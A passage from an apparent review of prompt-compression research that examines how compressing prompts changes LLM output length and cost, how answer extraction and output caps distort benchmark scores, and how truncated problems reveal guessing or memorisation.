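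If the means and the capped shares are both right, a few very long answers account for most of the HumanEval average. Eight per cent of 150 calls is 12, or four problems run three times each. Those 12 answers contribute 82 of the 131 tokens in the average. The other 92% averaged about 53 tokens, roughly twice the average with the full prompt. DeepSeek therefore usually wrote somewhat more and occasionally ran on until it was cut off. This may also help explain the pilot's average of 68 tokens, which is not far from 53, since a sample of ten problems would miss all the runaway answers about 40% of the time.

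Johnson also uses Tobit regression to estimate how long the MBPP answers would have been without a cap, and suggests an average above 2,000 tokens and an expansion of 100 or more. This method assumes that the lengths follow a bell curve whose upper part is hidden, but a bell curve that matches the reported mean and the 74% share has an average of only about 1,040 tokens. The printed formula is also the wrong one for this purpose, since it gives the average of the answers below the cap, and it has a plus sign where there should be a minus. If nearly every answer hit the cap, the experiment would have to be run again with a higher cap to show how much longer they would have been.

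### Smaller changes in other studies

Adeyemi and colleagues found much smaller increases when they removed function words such as "the" and "of" from the question (their L1 setting). The figures below are averages over five benchmarks.

| Model | Change in cost | Change in output tokens | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +15.4% | +18.0 | −15.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +5.1% | +12.9 | −15.7 |
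| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +3.1% | +9.9 | −15.7 |
| GPT-4o | −2.6% | +0.1 | −15.3 |

Three of the four models cost more to run with the shorter prompts. The abstract's figure of about 1.15 times the original cost is for GPT-5.4, which had the largest increase. The average is closer to 1.05 times. GPT-5.4 is also unusual because most of its billed output is hidden reasoning, so its visible answers may have grown by much less than 18 tokens, or not at all.

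These increases could be underestimates, because Adeyemi and colleagues lowered the output cap with each level of filtering. At the harsher settings, the cap makes the lengths almost meaningless. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, Claude Haiku 4.5's average output rose from 170.3 tokens with the full question to 192.4 at L1, then fell to 180.9 at L2, 146.7 at L3 and 20.0 at L4. The fall mainly tracks the cap, which was 200 tokens at L2, 150 at L3 and 20 at L4.

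In the same example, a small increase in answer length raised the total cost by 11%. At L1, the filter removed 9.2 input tokens per question, and Haiku's answers grew by 22.1 output tokens. At $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, a million questions cost $9.20 less for input and $110.50 more for output.

Zhang and colleagues counted the words in three models' responses to 1,000 questions, using the six compressors and random deletion described earlier. Averaged over all seven methods, GPT-3.5-Turbo's responses grew from 56.8 words to 58.0 and GPT-4o-mini's from 74.9 to 76.0, while Claude 3 Haiku's shrank from 124.6 to 121.8. These changes are only 1% to 2%, but for each model, all seven methods changed the average length in the same direction, which would be surprising if the changes were just noise.

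Zhang and colleagues and Johnson both tested GPT-4o-mini, so their results can be roughly compared. With about half of the prompt removed, the model's answers grew by 1.5% in Zhang and colleagues' test and by 26% to 52% in Johnson's. Much of the difference may arise because truncation removes the end of a prompt completely, whereas most of the compressors keep something from every part. Johnson's full-prompt answers also averaged only 22 to 33 tokens, so even a few extra tokens made a large percentage increase.

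In the original LLMLingua experiments, Jiang and colleagues plotted the length of the generated text against the amount of compression and found that answers generally got shorter as compression increased, though by different amounts on different datasets. They count this as a second saving, on top of the shorter prompt. *Prompt Compression in Production Task Orchestration* includes a table of earlier research that wrongly marks LLMLingua as not having measured output. This error matters because the LLMLingua result contradicts the idea that compression generally makes answers longer.

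### A randomised trial on real instructions

Benchmark problems have short, fixed answers, so they may be a poor guide to ordinary work. *Prompt Compression in Production Task Orchestration*, by Johnson and Charles Lee, reports a trial on 1,199 instructions from a system in which several AI agents pass tasks to one another. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, then randomly assigned each instruction to one of six treatments and sent the result to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a cap of 4,096 tokens.

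Three of the treatments kept 80%, 50% or 20% of the text. "Adaptive" removed more from repetitive passages than from varied ones, and "recency" removed more from the beginning of the instruction than from the end. This run used simple truncation, although the software could have used LLMLingua-2.

| Treatment | Runs | Mean input tokens | Mean output tokens | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
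| Full instruction | 59 | 107 | 916 | – |
| r = 0.8 | 60 | 88 | 788 | −14.1% |
| r = 0.5 | 60 | 61 | 664 | −27.9% |
| r = 0.2 | 61 | 40 | 946 | +1.8% |
| Adaptive | 59 | 74 | 786 | −14.5% |
| Recency | 59 | 65 | 704 | −23.5% |

Only 358 of the 1,199 calls succeeded, mostly because the researchers' account ran out of credit. The failures were spread evenly across the treatments, so the comparison between them is reasonably fair. But the successful calls came early in the run and mostly used short instructions. Only six came from the longest third, and none were validation or review tasks. The results are therefore weak evidence about long prompts, where compression could save the most.

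Almost all of the 27.9% saving at r = 0.5 came from shorter answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Removing 46 input tokens per call saved $138 per million calls, while the 252 fewer output tokens saved $3,780, or 96% of the total saving. If the answers had stayed the same length, the shorter prompt would have saved 1%, and deleting the whole instruction would have saved only 2.3%.

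At r = 0.2, the average answer was 3% longer than with the full instruction, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% shorter to 44% longer. The paper calls this a qualitative replication of the DeepSeek result, but the interval is equally compatible with a large fall in length. The 1.8% rise in cost is just as uncertain. In another analysis that averages over every assigned instruction, including those whose calls failed, r = 0.2 was 5.6% cheaper than the full instruction.

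Such averages can be unstable. In an earlier pilot with five runs per treatment, answers at r = 0.8 were 33% longer than with the full instruction and answers at r = 0.2 were 74% shorter, but both differences changed direction in the larger trial.

### How much longer can an answer get before the saving is gone?

The trial paper gives a formula for the point at which a longer answer cancels the saving on the prompt. Let I be the number of input tokens in the full prompt and O the number of output tokens in the usual answer, with prices p_in and p_out per token. The full prompt costs

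I × p_in + O × p_out.

After compression, the model reads rI tokens and writes eO, where e is the output expansion, so the cost is

rI × p_in + eO × p_out.

The two costs are equal when the saving on input matches the extra spending on output:

(1 − r) × I × p_in = (e − 1) × O × p_out.

If k is the output price divided by the input price, solving for e gives the largest expansion that does not lose money:

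e_max = 1 + (1 − r) × I / (k × O).

For the trial, I = 107, O = 916 and k = 5. At r = 0.5, e_max is 1 + 53.5 / 4,580 = 1.012, so the answer can grow by 1.2%, or about 11 tokens. At r = 0.2, e_max is 1 + 85.6 / 4,580 = 1.019, or about 17 tokens. The average answer at r = 0.2 was 30 tokens longer, so the cost went up.

The limit is so tight because the answers were almost nine times as long as the prompts. By contrast, with the same prices and r = 0.5, an agent that reads 10,000 tokens of files and writes 500 tokens has an e_max of 1 + 5,000 / 2,500 = 3, so its answer could triple in length before compression lost money. Longer answers are mainly a financial risk for short prompts, where compression has little to save.

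The formula also counts only the price of tokens, so a shorter answer always looks like a gain, even if it leaves out half the work.

### Why the length changes

The usual explanation for longer answers is that the model is uncertain what the user wants, so it covers several possibilities. Johnson calls this verbose compensation. The trial paper connects it to research on "verbosity compensation", the repetition, vagueness and long lists that tend to appear when a model is uncertain.

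Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Random deletion destroys more useful information than a real compressor, and in Zhang and colleagues' test it produced the longest responses from both GPT models. In the trial, 12 of the answers at r = 0.2 were longer than 1,200 tokens, while most of the others were between 400 and 800. The long answers were often responses to instructions that had lost a reference to an earlier task or part of a numbered list. But the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and they acknowledge they did not check the answers for hedging or lists of alternatives. Claude 3 Haiku's shorter responses after random deletion don't fit the explanation.

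DeepSeek's behaviour on MBPP may have a simpler cause. The example prompt quoted earlier includes an instruction to be brief, "Only provide the code", which truncation eventually removes. At r = 0.7, the 21-word example keeps that instruction but loses nearly all of the task, and DeepSeek's answers averaged 45 tokens. At r = 0.5, the example stops at "Only provide", though a slightly longer prompt would keep the whole instruction, and answers averaged 298 tokens. At r = 0.3, the instruction is gone, and answers averaged 1,020 tokens.

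If uncertainty about the task were the main cause, the answers should already have been long at r = 0.7. Losing the brevity instruction explains the pattern better, unless the system prompt repeated it. Moving "Only provide the code" into the system prompt, where it wouldn't be truncated, would test this. If DeepSeek's answers stayed short, the 56-fold expansion would come from losing that instruction rather than from a general response to compressed prompts.

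GPT-4o-mini lost the same sentence and still averaged only 39 tokens, so the models must also differ in how much they write by default. Johnson suggests three reasons why DeepSeek might write more: its training may not penalise long answers, it may send damaged prompts to the wrong parts of its network, and it may lose information when it stores what it has read. Johnson describes all three as untested. The last two would explain confused answers better than long ones.

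The trial paper suggests that moderate compression shortens answers by removing repetition and boilerplate, which makes the instructions clearer and the response more focused. But truncation deletes text by position, so it can remove tasks as well as repetition. Take the instruction "Write the login page, add tests, and update the documentation." Keeping the first half of the words leaves "Write the login page, add", which contains only one complete task, so a shorter answer is natural. Keeping the first fifth leaves "Write the", so the model has to guess the task and the answer could be any length. This would produce the same pattern as the trial, with shorter answers at r = 0.5 and unpredictable lengths at r = 0.2.

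The trial's quality measure also suggests that the answers left out some of the requested work. The researchers scored how close each answer was in meaning to an answer to the full instruction, with 1 meaning identical. They had hoped for a treatment that saved at least 30% with an average similarity of 0.85. At r = 0.5 the average was 0.72, and only 13% of the answers reached 0.85. Two good answers to the same request can differ in wording, so a low score doesn't prove that an answer is incomplete. Running the full instruction twice would have shown how much similarity to expect without compression.

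The shorter answers with LLMLingua probably have another cause. On GSM8K, LLMLingua mainly shortens the worked examples in the prompt, and the model may imitate their brevity when it writes its own solutions.

If a model reasons before it answers, the extra length may be in its hidden reasoning. GPT-5.4 could be using its additional tokens to work out what a damaged question means, then giving an answer no longer than before. The user would pay for the added reasoning without seeing it, and a study that counted only the words in the visible answer would find no expansion.

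## How much of the change comes from the scoring?

In some experiments, scoring accounts for nearly all of the change. Adeyemi and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the complete GSM8K questions twice, and it scored 22.4% with one system prompt and 95.1% with another. That 73-percentage-point gap is wider than the 68 points GPT-4o lost when the word filter left only nouns, verbs and numbers.

### One model, two scores

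Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored very differently with these same two prompts. One is neutral, and the other asks for step-by-step reasoning and a last line beginning "Answer:". The output cap was 400 tokens with both.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.4% | 95.1% | +72.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 97.1% | +60.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 41.9% | 51.3% | +9.4 |
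| Gemma-4-E4B | 65.1% | 74.0% | +8.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.8% | 96.9% | +6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.4% | 82.4% | +5.0 |
| GPT-4o | 89.8% | 91.5% | +1.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31.1% | 21.5% | −9.6 |

The step-by-step prompt could have improved the Claude models' reasoning, kept their answers within the cap, or made the answers easier for the marking program to find. Better reasoning is unlikely to explain much of the change, because Claude Haiku writes explanations even without being prompted to. With the neutral prompt, its answers to CommonsenseQA averaged 170 tokens, although a single letter would have been enough.

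The 400-token cap is a weak explanation too. Haiku scored 95.1% when it solved the problems step by step, so most of those solutions must have fitted under the cap. For the cap to explain its score on the neutral prompt, its answers there would have to be much longer. When Adeyemi and colleagues removed function words from the questions and lowered the cap to 300, Haiku's score rose to 24.6% and Sonnet's to 41.2%. If the cap had been cutting off most of the answers, lowering it should have reduced the scores.

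That leaves answer extraction, the step in which a program searches the model's text for the final answer. A solution that ends "so Janet earns $18 at the market each day" is correct, but the program may not recognise it because it has no "Answer:" line. Adeyemi and colleagues count every answer they can't extract as wrong. Their audit found that extraction succeeded less than 95% of the time in 45 of 80 uncompressed runs (eight models, five benchmarks and two system prompts), but they flag only eight of those 45 in the results tables. Neither Claude score on GSM8K is flagged, but so many flags are missing that this isn't evidence that extraction worked.

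Reading a sample of the roughly 1,000 Haiku answers marked wrong would show how much of the 73-point gap comes from extraction. *GEMS* (2026) describes such a check on 50 GSM8K problems. The researchers looked at every answer their program had marked wrong and sorted them into correct answers the program had missed, answers that reached the 8,000-token limit without finishing, and real miscalculations. They rescored only the missed answers as correct.

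Extraction failure rates can vary widely between models and benchmarks. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a pattern-matching program failed to find an answer in 97.6% of one 1.7-billion-parameter model's responses to ARC-Challenge, a science test, while the rate for most other models was close to zero. Apertus-70B's rate was 0.1% on ARC-Challenge but 21.2% on GPQA, which has much harder questions. Number formats can also cause errors. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examines a program for a multilingual version of GSM8K that treats every full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it, so a German answer of "1.000", meaning one thousand, would become 1.

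### Why shorter answers can seem better

When missed answers count as wrong, the score is a product:

accuracy = share of answers the program can read × share of those that are right.

Accuracy can therefore never exceed the extraction rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on CommonsenseQA with the neutral prompt, the program could extract 3.7% of the answers, and the score was 1.0%. With the "Answer:" line, the score was 88.2%. Removing function words from the questions appeared to raise the neutral-prompt score from 1.0% to 6.0%.

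The largest apparent gain in the study comes from shortening the answers instead of the questions. When Adeyemi and colleagues gave Gemma-4-E4B complete MMLU-STEM questions and told it to write without function words, its score rose from 36.5% to 71.9%. The share of answers the scoring program could read also rose, from 49.2% to 87.9%. Dividing the score by that share shows that 74% of the readable answers were right before the change and 82% after it. If the newly readable answers had been right 74% of the time, the score would have risen by 29 points without any improvement in the answers. The remaining 6 or 7 points, out of about 35, could come from better reasoning or from a difference in which questions had readable answers.

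Length probably explains the unreadable answers. A solution in full sentences may reach its 400-token cap before it gets to the final "Answer:" line, while a terse one finishes in time, even under its lower cap of 300. A missing format instruction can't be the cause, because both prompts asked for that line.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score also rose on the same test, from 62.9% to 66.6%, but its extraction rate rose by 14.1 points. The product formula implies that a smaller share of its readable answers were right. The terse style may have harmed the model's reasoning, or the newly readable answers may have come from harder questions. Either way, the higher score is not evidence that the answers improved.

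To guard against this problem, Adeyemi and colleagues accept a gain as real only if the program could read at least 95% of the uncompressed answers. But their measure of robustness has no such safeguard. It divides a model's average accuracy when it answers tersely by its average accuracy when the questions are stripped of function words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 2.71 and Gemma-4-E4B, the most robust model by this measure, scores 3.70. Most of this supposed robustness was there before any compression, since the same division for the two uncompressed runs, with full questions and no demand for brevity, gives 2.07 for Sonnet and 2.30 for Gemma.

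### A cap that shrinks with the prompt

Another problem with the input sweep is that Adeyemi and colleagues also lowered the output cap, from 400 tokens to 20, as they removed more of each question. The system prompt stayed the same, so the models had no instruction to be brief. At the last level their answers averaged 19.8 tokens, so almost all of them hit the cap. Twenty tokens is about enough to write "To find how much Janet makes each day, we first need to work out how many eggs".

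The BoolQ scores show how little the last level measures. BoolQ's questions are yes-or-no, so random guessing would get about half of them right, but GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all scored 0.0% at that level. With the complete question, the same 20-token cap and an instruction to answer in 15 tokens or fewer, they scored between 87% and 91%. The 15 or fewer words left of the question at the last level may well have been too few to answer from, but these scores can't show whether they were.

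On GSM8K, the cap lowers GPT-4o's score even when the question is complete. The model scored 91.5% with 400 tokens and full sentences, and 57.5% when it had to answer within 20 tokens. With the shortened question and the same 20-token cap, it scored 0.4%. The 57.5% result doesn't isolate the cap's share of that loss, because the model was also told to be brief. A sweep that kept the limit at 400 tokens throughout would have avoided this problem.

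Results at the milder levels are more reliable, at least for models with a sound baseline. GPT-4o scored 89.8% on GSM8K with the neutral prompt, so the scoring program must have extracted at least that share of its answers. Its score fell 15 points when the prompts lost their function words, with 300 tokens still available, and this drop probably reflects real damage to the questions. For the Claude models, extraction failures in the baseline would have hidden a similar loss.

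### Reasoning that runs out of room

Reasoning models need more room because the working they write before an answer usually counts towards the cap. Adeyemi and colleagues left Kimi-K2.6 out of their averages because, when told to write tersely, it used all its tokens on reasoning and returned no visible text for at least 99% of the questions. They kept DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whose best GSM8K score was 51.3%. In *SEER*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the same model up to 16,384 tokens for coding problems, and its reasoning averaged 2,459 tokens on a cleaned-up version of MBPP and 4,099 on HumanEval. School maths may need fewer tokens, but the 400-token cap was probably too low for many of the GSM8K problems.

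GPT-5.4 also reasons before it answers, and on BoolQ it used about 198 tokens for every 56 it showed. But the model may not have been GPT-5.4. The study lists its identifier as gpt-5-2025-08-07, which *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) lists for GPT-5. The scores labelled GPT-5.4 therefore probably belong to a GPT-5 version from August 2025. The identifier for Claude Sonnet 4.6 also contains a September 2025 date, although the study cites a 2026 system card for that model.

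Even a limit of 16,384 tokens cuts off some answers. The table shows the share of answers that hit this limit in the *SEER* experiments. In those experiments, LiveCodeBench is a set of 1,055 harder programming problems.

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP (cleaned up) | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 8.7% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 11.4% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 11.6% | 6.6% | 19.0% |
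| gpt-oss-20b | 0.6% | 0.8% | 8.8% |

Most of these answers would not have finished under a higher cap either. Across nine models, Huang and colleagues' *SEER* study counted 3,298 answers that hit the cap, and 2,848 of them (86%) were loops, in which the same sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. Nine in ten of the cut-off answers came from LiveCodeBench, so the 86% figure mainly describes hard problems. Marking a loop as wrong is reasonable because the model has failed to produce an answer, but a cap of 400 tokens also stops reasoning that was going well. Loops are especially common at low temperatures, and compression sweeps usually set the temperature to 0.

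An answer that hits the cap can still pass. Qwen3.5-397B solved 157 of the 164 HumanEval problems, although 19 of its answers hit the cap. At least 12 of those 19 must have passed, unless the two counts come from different runs. The model may have written working code before it was cut off.

A cap can also change how large an improvement appears. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on text-based games, then tested it on 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of algebra, logic and puzzle tasks. They ran the test separately at each cap, with three attempts per problem.

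| Output cap (tokens) | Before training | After training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 21.2% | 23.4% | 2.2 |
| 8,000 | 44.1% | 53.3% | 9.2 |
| 16,000 | 54.2% | 62.6% | 8.4 |
| 32,000 | 56.0% | 63.5% | 7.4 |

When the cap rose from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, the untrained model's score more than doubled, and the gain from training looked about four times as large. At 32,000 tokens, 22.6% of the untrained model's answers hit the cap, compared with 6.5% after training, so some of the gain may come from finishing more often rather than reasoning better. The cap also affected whether the model trained on games beat one trained on maths.

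A compression sweep therefore needs a constant cap, but a constant cap is not always enough. Suppose a model needs 350 tokens to solve a complete problem and 450 to solve a damaged version, because it first has to work out what the question means. With a cap of 400, the answer to the damaged version is marked wrong and the loss looks like a failure to understand, whereas a cap of 1,000 would show a correct answer that took 100 more tokens. The increase can be far larger than this, as DeepSeek's answers of more than 1,000 tokens to truncated MBPP prompts show.

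### Is sensitivity to wording mostly a scoring error?

Researchers disagree about how far this problem extends beyond compression. Many studies report that small changes in a prompt's wording cause large changes in scores. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of this variation comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 versions of the instructions for each. For the multiple-choice tests, they first used log-likelihood scoring, which picks the option the model gives the highest probability instead of reading a written answer. Then they had each model write its answer and used another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to judge whether it matched the correct one.

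On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with 0.5 points with the judge. (The paper gives the range with the judge as 17 points, but 12 scores with that range must have a standard deviation of at least 3.5, so the range was probably 1.7.) A judge isn't always necessary. On MATH, a program that could recognise different forms of the same expression gave results about as stable as the judge's, so the instability comes from rigid rules, not rules in general.

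Hua and colleagues also had people mark 600 answers per benchmark, covering 50 questions with all 12 versions of the instructions. The verdict was the same for all 12 versions on 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, 68% of the MATH questions and 52% of the GPQA questions. Even with people doing the marking, a change of wording turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, on nearly half of the GPQA questions. Hua and colleagues conclude that wording has minimal impact on correctness, but these results suggest a larger effect on MATH and GPQA.

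By contrast, Romanou and colleagues found that edits that should preserve a question's meaning, such as typos, extra spaces and paraphrases, could account for up to half of the variance in whether a model's answers were right. A model's average score can still hardly move when its individual answers are this unstable. For example, if a model always gets 80% of the questions right and gets each of the other 20% right half the time, depending on the wording, its average stays near 90%. The total variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the part due to wording is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, which is more than half.

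The two studies also agree about paraphrases. Even the most harmful type of paraphrase lowered the scores of the six open models by 1.2 points or less on average, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 0.4, though GPT-5's fell by 5.7. The large losses came from edits that Hua and colleagues didn't test. The worst change to individual words, such as adding typos, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Padding the prompt with characters such as quotation marks lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 21.6 points, and the paper's headline figure comes from this result. Some of this could still be a scoring effect, since the models had to reply with an answer letter and odd punctuation may change how they write it.

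Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, typos, extra spaces and the deletion of common words such as "the" lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 2.8 points. Deleting common words closely resembles the mildest word filter in the compression study. When Adeyemi and colleagues removed function words from ARC-Easy, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell by 36 points, from 65.6% to 29.2%. The models differ, and Opus 4.5's prompts may have lost fewer words. But the gap is so large that much of the 36-point fall may come from answers the scorer couldn't read, rather than from a failure to understand questions without "the" and "of".

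*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) suggests that answers can also be unstable because the model hasn't mastered the task. The paper tested nine open models with 24 variations of each prompt and its settings. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in how consistently a model answered. On IMDB, which involves classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the models were at least 95% accurate and gave the same answer in all 24 cases for 81% to 94% of the reviews. If this pattern holds for commercial models, Claude Haiku's 73-point swing on GSM8K, which it can clearly solve, is further evidence of a scoring fault.

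Replacing a rigid scoring program with a model as judge introduces other errors. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 models as judges by giving each the same item with two wordings of the marking instruction. It also repeated one wording unchanged, because a judge doesn't always agree with itself. Agreement between the two wordings was lower than agreement between the repeats, by an average of 18.1 percentage points for rating a summary's coherence from one to five and 5.7 points for deciding whether a statement is true.

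This warning about judges is fair, but it is a weaker objection to using one for GSM8K. The judges in Bellibatlu and colleagues' study had to decide for themselves whether a statement was true, while a GSM8K judge is given the correct number and only has to check that the model's answer matches. A compression sweep would also use the same marking instruction at every prompt length, so sensitivity to that instruction need not create a difference between lengths. A greater risk is that the judge treats long and short answers differently, or gives credit to a solution that was on track to reach the right number but was cut off.

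## What does it mean when a score survives the loss of the question?

When a model scores the same after most of a question is deleted, the deleted text may have been redundant. The model may also have guessed the answer or memorized the problem during training, or the experiment may not have done what the paper says. Of these explanations, only redundancy is a good reason to compress prompts.

Truncating the problem about Janet's ducks to r = 0.3 removes the question, so a model that still answers $18 can't have worked out the answer from the text it received.

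### Telling the explanations apart

Three checks separate redundancy, guessing and memory.

| Explanation | Can a careful reader solve the shortened problem? | Newly written problems, cut the same way | Question deleted, answer choices kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deleted text was redundant | yes | score holds | score falls to chance |
| The answer can be guessed | no | score holds if the new problems contain similar clues | score holds |
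| The model memorised the problem | no | score falls | score may hold if the model recognises the choices |

A real score can mix all three, since a model may remember some problems and guess others. The stock openings of MBPP tasks are a clear case of redundancy, because removing them doesn't lower models' scores.

To detect a faulty experiment, we need a different check. We can ask whether the procedure described in the paper could have produced the reported scores, and then read the prompts and answers if they are public.

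### Guessing from the answer choices

Models can often answer multiple-choice questions when they see only the answer choices. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four models only the choices from three tests. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and test, the model beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer, by up to 33 percentage points. Memorisation alone didn't explain the results. The models could sometimes infer the missing question, and they also seemed to compare the choices with one another.

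Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured how much the choices reveal about the right answer. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the answer from the choices alone, then tested it on questions held back from training.

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Trained on choices only |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
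| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |

MMLU-Pro is meant to be a harder version of MMLU, with ten choices instead of four. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong answers, and they seem to have made the right one easier to spot. Filtering a benchmark doesn't reliably help either. GoldenSwag is a subset of an older test, HellaSwag, and was filtered partly to reduce this problem, but the trained model scored 93% on it and 87% on HellaSwag.

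These scores show how much information the choices contain, which is more than an ordinary model will use. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the choices alone. That is the better baseline for a compression sweep, because the models in a sweep haven't had that training. Only the points above that baseline can show how much the question still helps after a cut.

On some tests, ignoring the question gives a score much closer to chance. In *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026), a rule that ignored the question and picked whichever option had most often been correct in the training data scored 28.1%, against 25.0% for chance. The paper also describes a control that pairs each question with the choices from another question. A model that relies on the question should then fall to chance, while one that relies on the choices may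 still pick the answer marked correct for the original question.

Models may not use these shortcuts when they can see the question. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) tested 12 models on 820 questions chosen to expose reliance on the choices, and found no sign of it when the prompt included both the question and the choices. This is reassuring about ordinary leaderboard scores but less so about scores on compressed prompts, because a model may rely more on the choices when the question is damaged.

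GSM8K, HumanEval and MBPP have no answer choices, so guessing is much harder. The most similar clue is a function name that describes the task, which was enough for small models to solve some MBPP problems.

### Completing a problem from memory

Truncation can also test whether a model has memorised problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 80%, 60% or 40% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They recorded how often a model wrote the missing text word for word, and how often its continuation contained the right answer.

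One problem asks how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. The first 40% of its text ends before 2²⁴ appears. Given only that part, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, completed the question exactly and correctly answered 7. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model of similar size from Meta, wrote a different question, a multiple-choice one about divisors.

Given 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised for maths, reproduced the rest exactly 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Given 40%, the figures were 39.2% and 0.6%. But when Qwen was given 60% of each of the 100 problems in a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which came out after the model, it completed none of them.

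The results on AIME, an American school competition, show the same contrast between old and new problems. Over 16 attempts per problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 18.3% on the complete 2024 problems and 14.2% with only 40% of the text. On the 2025 problems, which are newer than the model, its average fell from 6.9% to zero. Each year has only 30 problems, but it is hard to explain how the model kept most of its 2024 score without most of the text unless it had memorized problems.

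The table gives the share of MATH-500 problems for which the continuation contained the right answer.

| Model | Full problem | First 80% | First 60% | First 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.2% | 63.8% | 53.6% | 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.6% | 53.8% | 31.8% | 16.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.6% | 24.8% | 15.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.0% |

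Wu and colleagues contrast the 53.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the 2.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. This exaggerates the difference, because Llama-3.1-8B solved only 1.6% of the complete problems, so its score could hardly fall. The "Instruct" versions, which have extra training in following instructions, are a fairer comparison. With 60% of the text, the Qwen version kept 38% of its full score and the Llama version kept 34%. The exact completions are therefore much stronger evidence of memorisation than the answers.

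The Instruct results also suggest that extra training can hide memorised text, perhaps because the model replies to its prompt instead of continuing it. The prompt's format has a similar effect. When Wu and colleagues put the partial problems into a chat format, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score with 60% of the text fell from 53.6% to 20.2%, a larger drop than on the complete problems. People normally use commercial models through a chat format, so a low score on a truncated prompt doesn't show that such a model has never seen the problem.

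### Follow-ups to the completion test

The test was originally meant to explain a strange result in reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for good answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues argue that the training helped the model retrieve answers it had already memorized. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains.

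Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the completion test in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* and found the same pattern in Qwen3-8B, a later model, but not in Llama-3.1-8B or in OLMo 2, which has public training data. They could also strengthen or weaken the apparent recall by turning certain neurons in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B up or down. However, they counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training with unreliable rewards and right afterwards, so they assumed part of their conclusion when choosing the problems.

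*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) uses SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, to test whether Qwen is simply good at finishing any text, and reports that most of Qwen's advantage disappears on it. The paper treats a successful completion as strong evidence of overlap with the training data, but warns that the test will miss some cases.

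Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, checked both kinds of error on seven open models. False alarms are common when only a few words are missing, because the end of a problem often follows from the beginning. One version of the test counts a problem as memorised if the model's text overlaps heavily with the missing text. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this version flagged 31.5% of MATH-500 problems with eight or fewer words missing, but only 5.5% of those with 25 or more. When problems are cut to 60% of their length, more than a third of MATH-500 problems have eight or fewer words missing.

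Exact matching is safer, except when only a little of the text is removed. Anand used 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026 as a control. Given 80% of the text, the models completed 8.6% of the problems exactly, and 6.2% of the 2026 problems, which are newer than all seven models. Many AIME problems end with a short request that is easy to predict, such as "Find m+n". Given 60% or less, the models completed none exactly. The 54.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B therefore still looks like memorisation.

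The test can also miss memorised problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is Qwen2.5-Math-7B after further training on another model's reasoning. Anand found that it completed 2.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly when given 60% of their text. It may have lost the ability to recite the leaked problems while keeping some benefit from them, although the experiment doesn't prove this.

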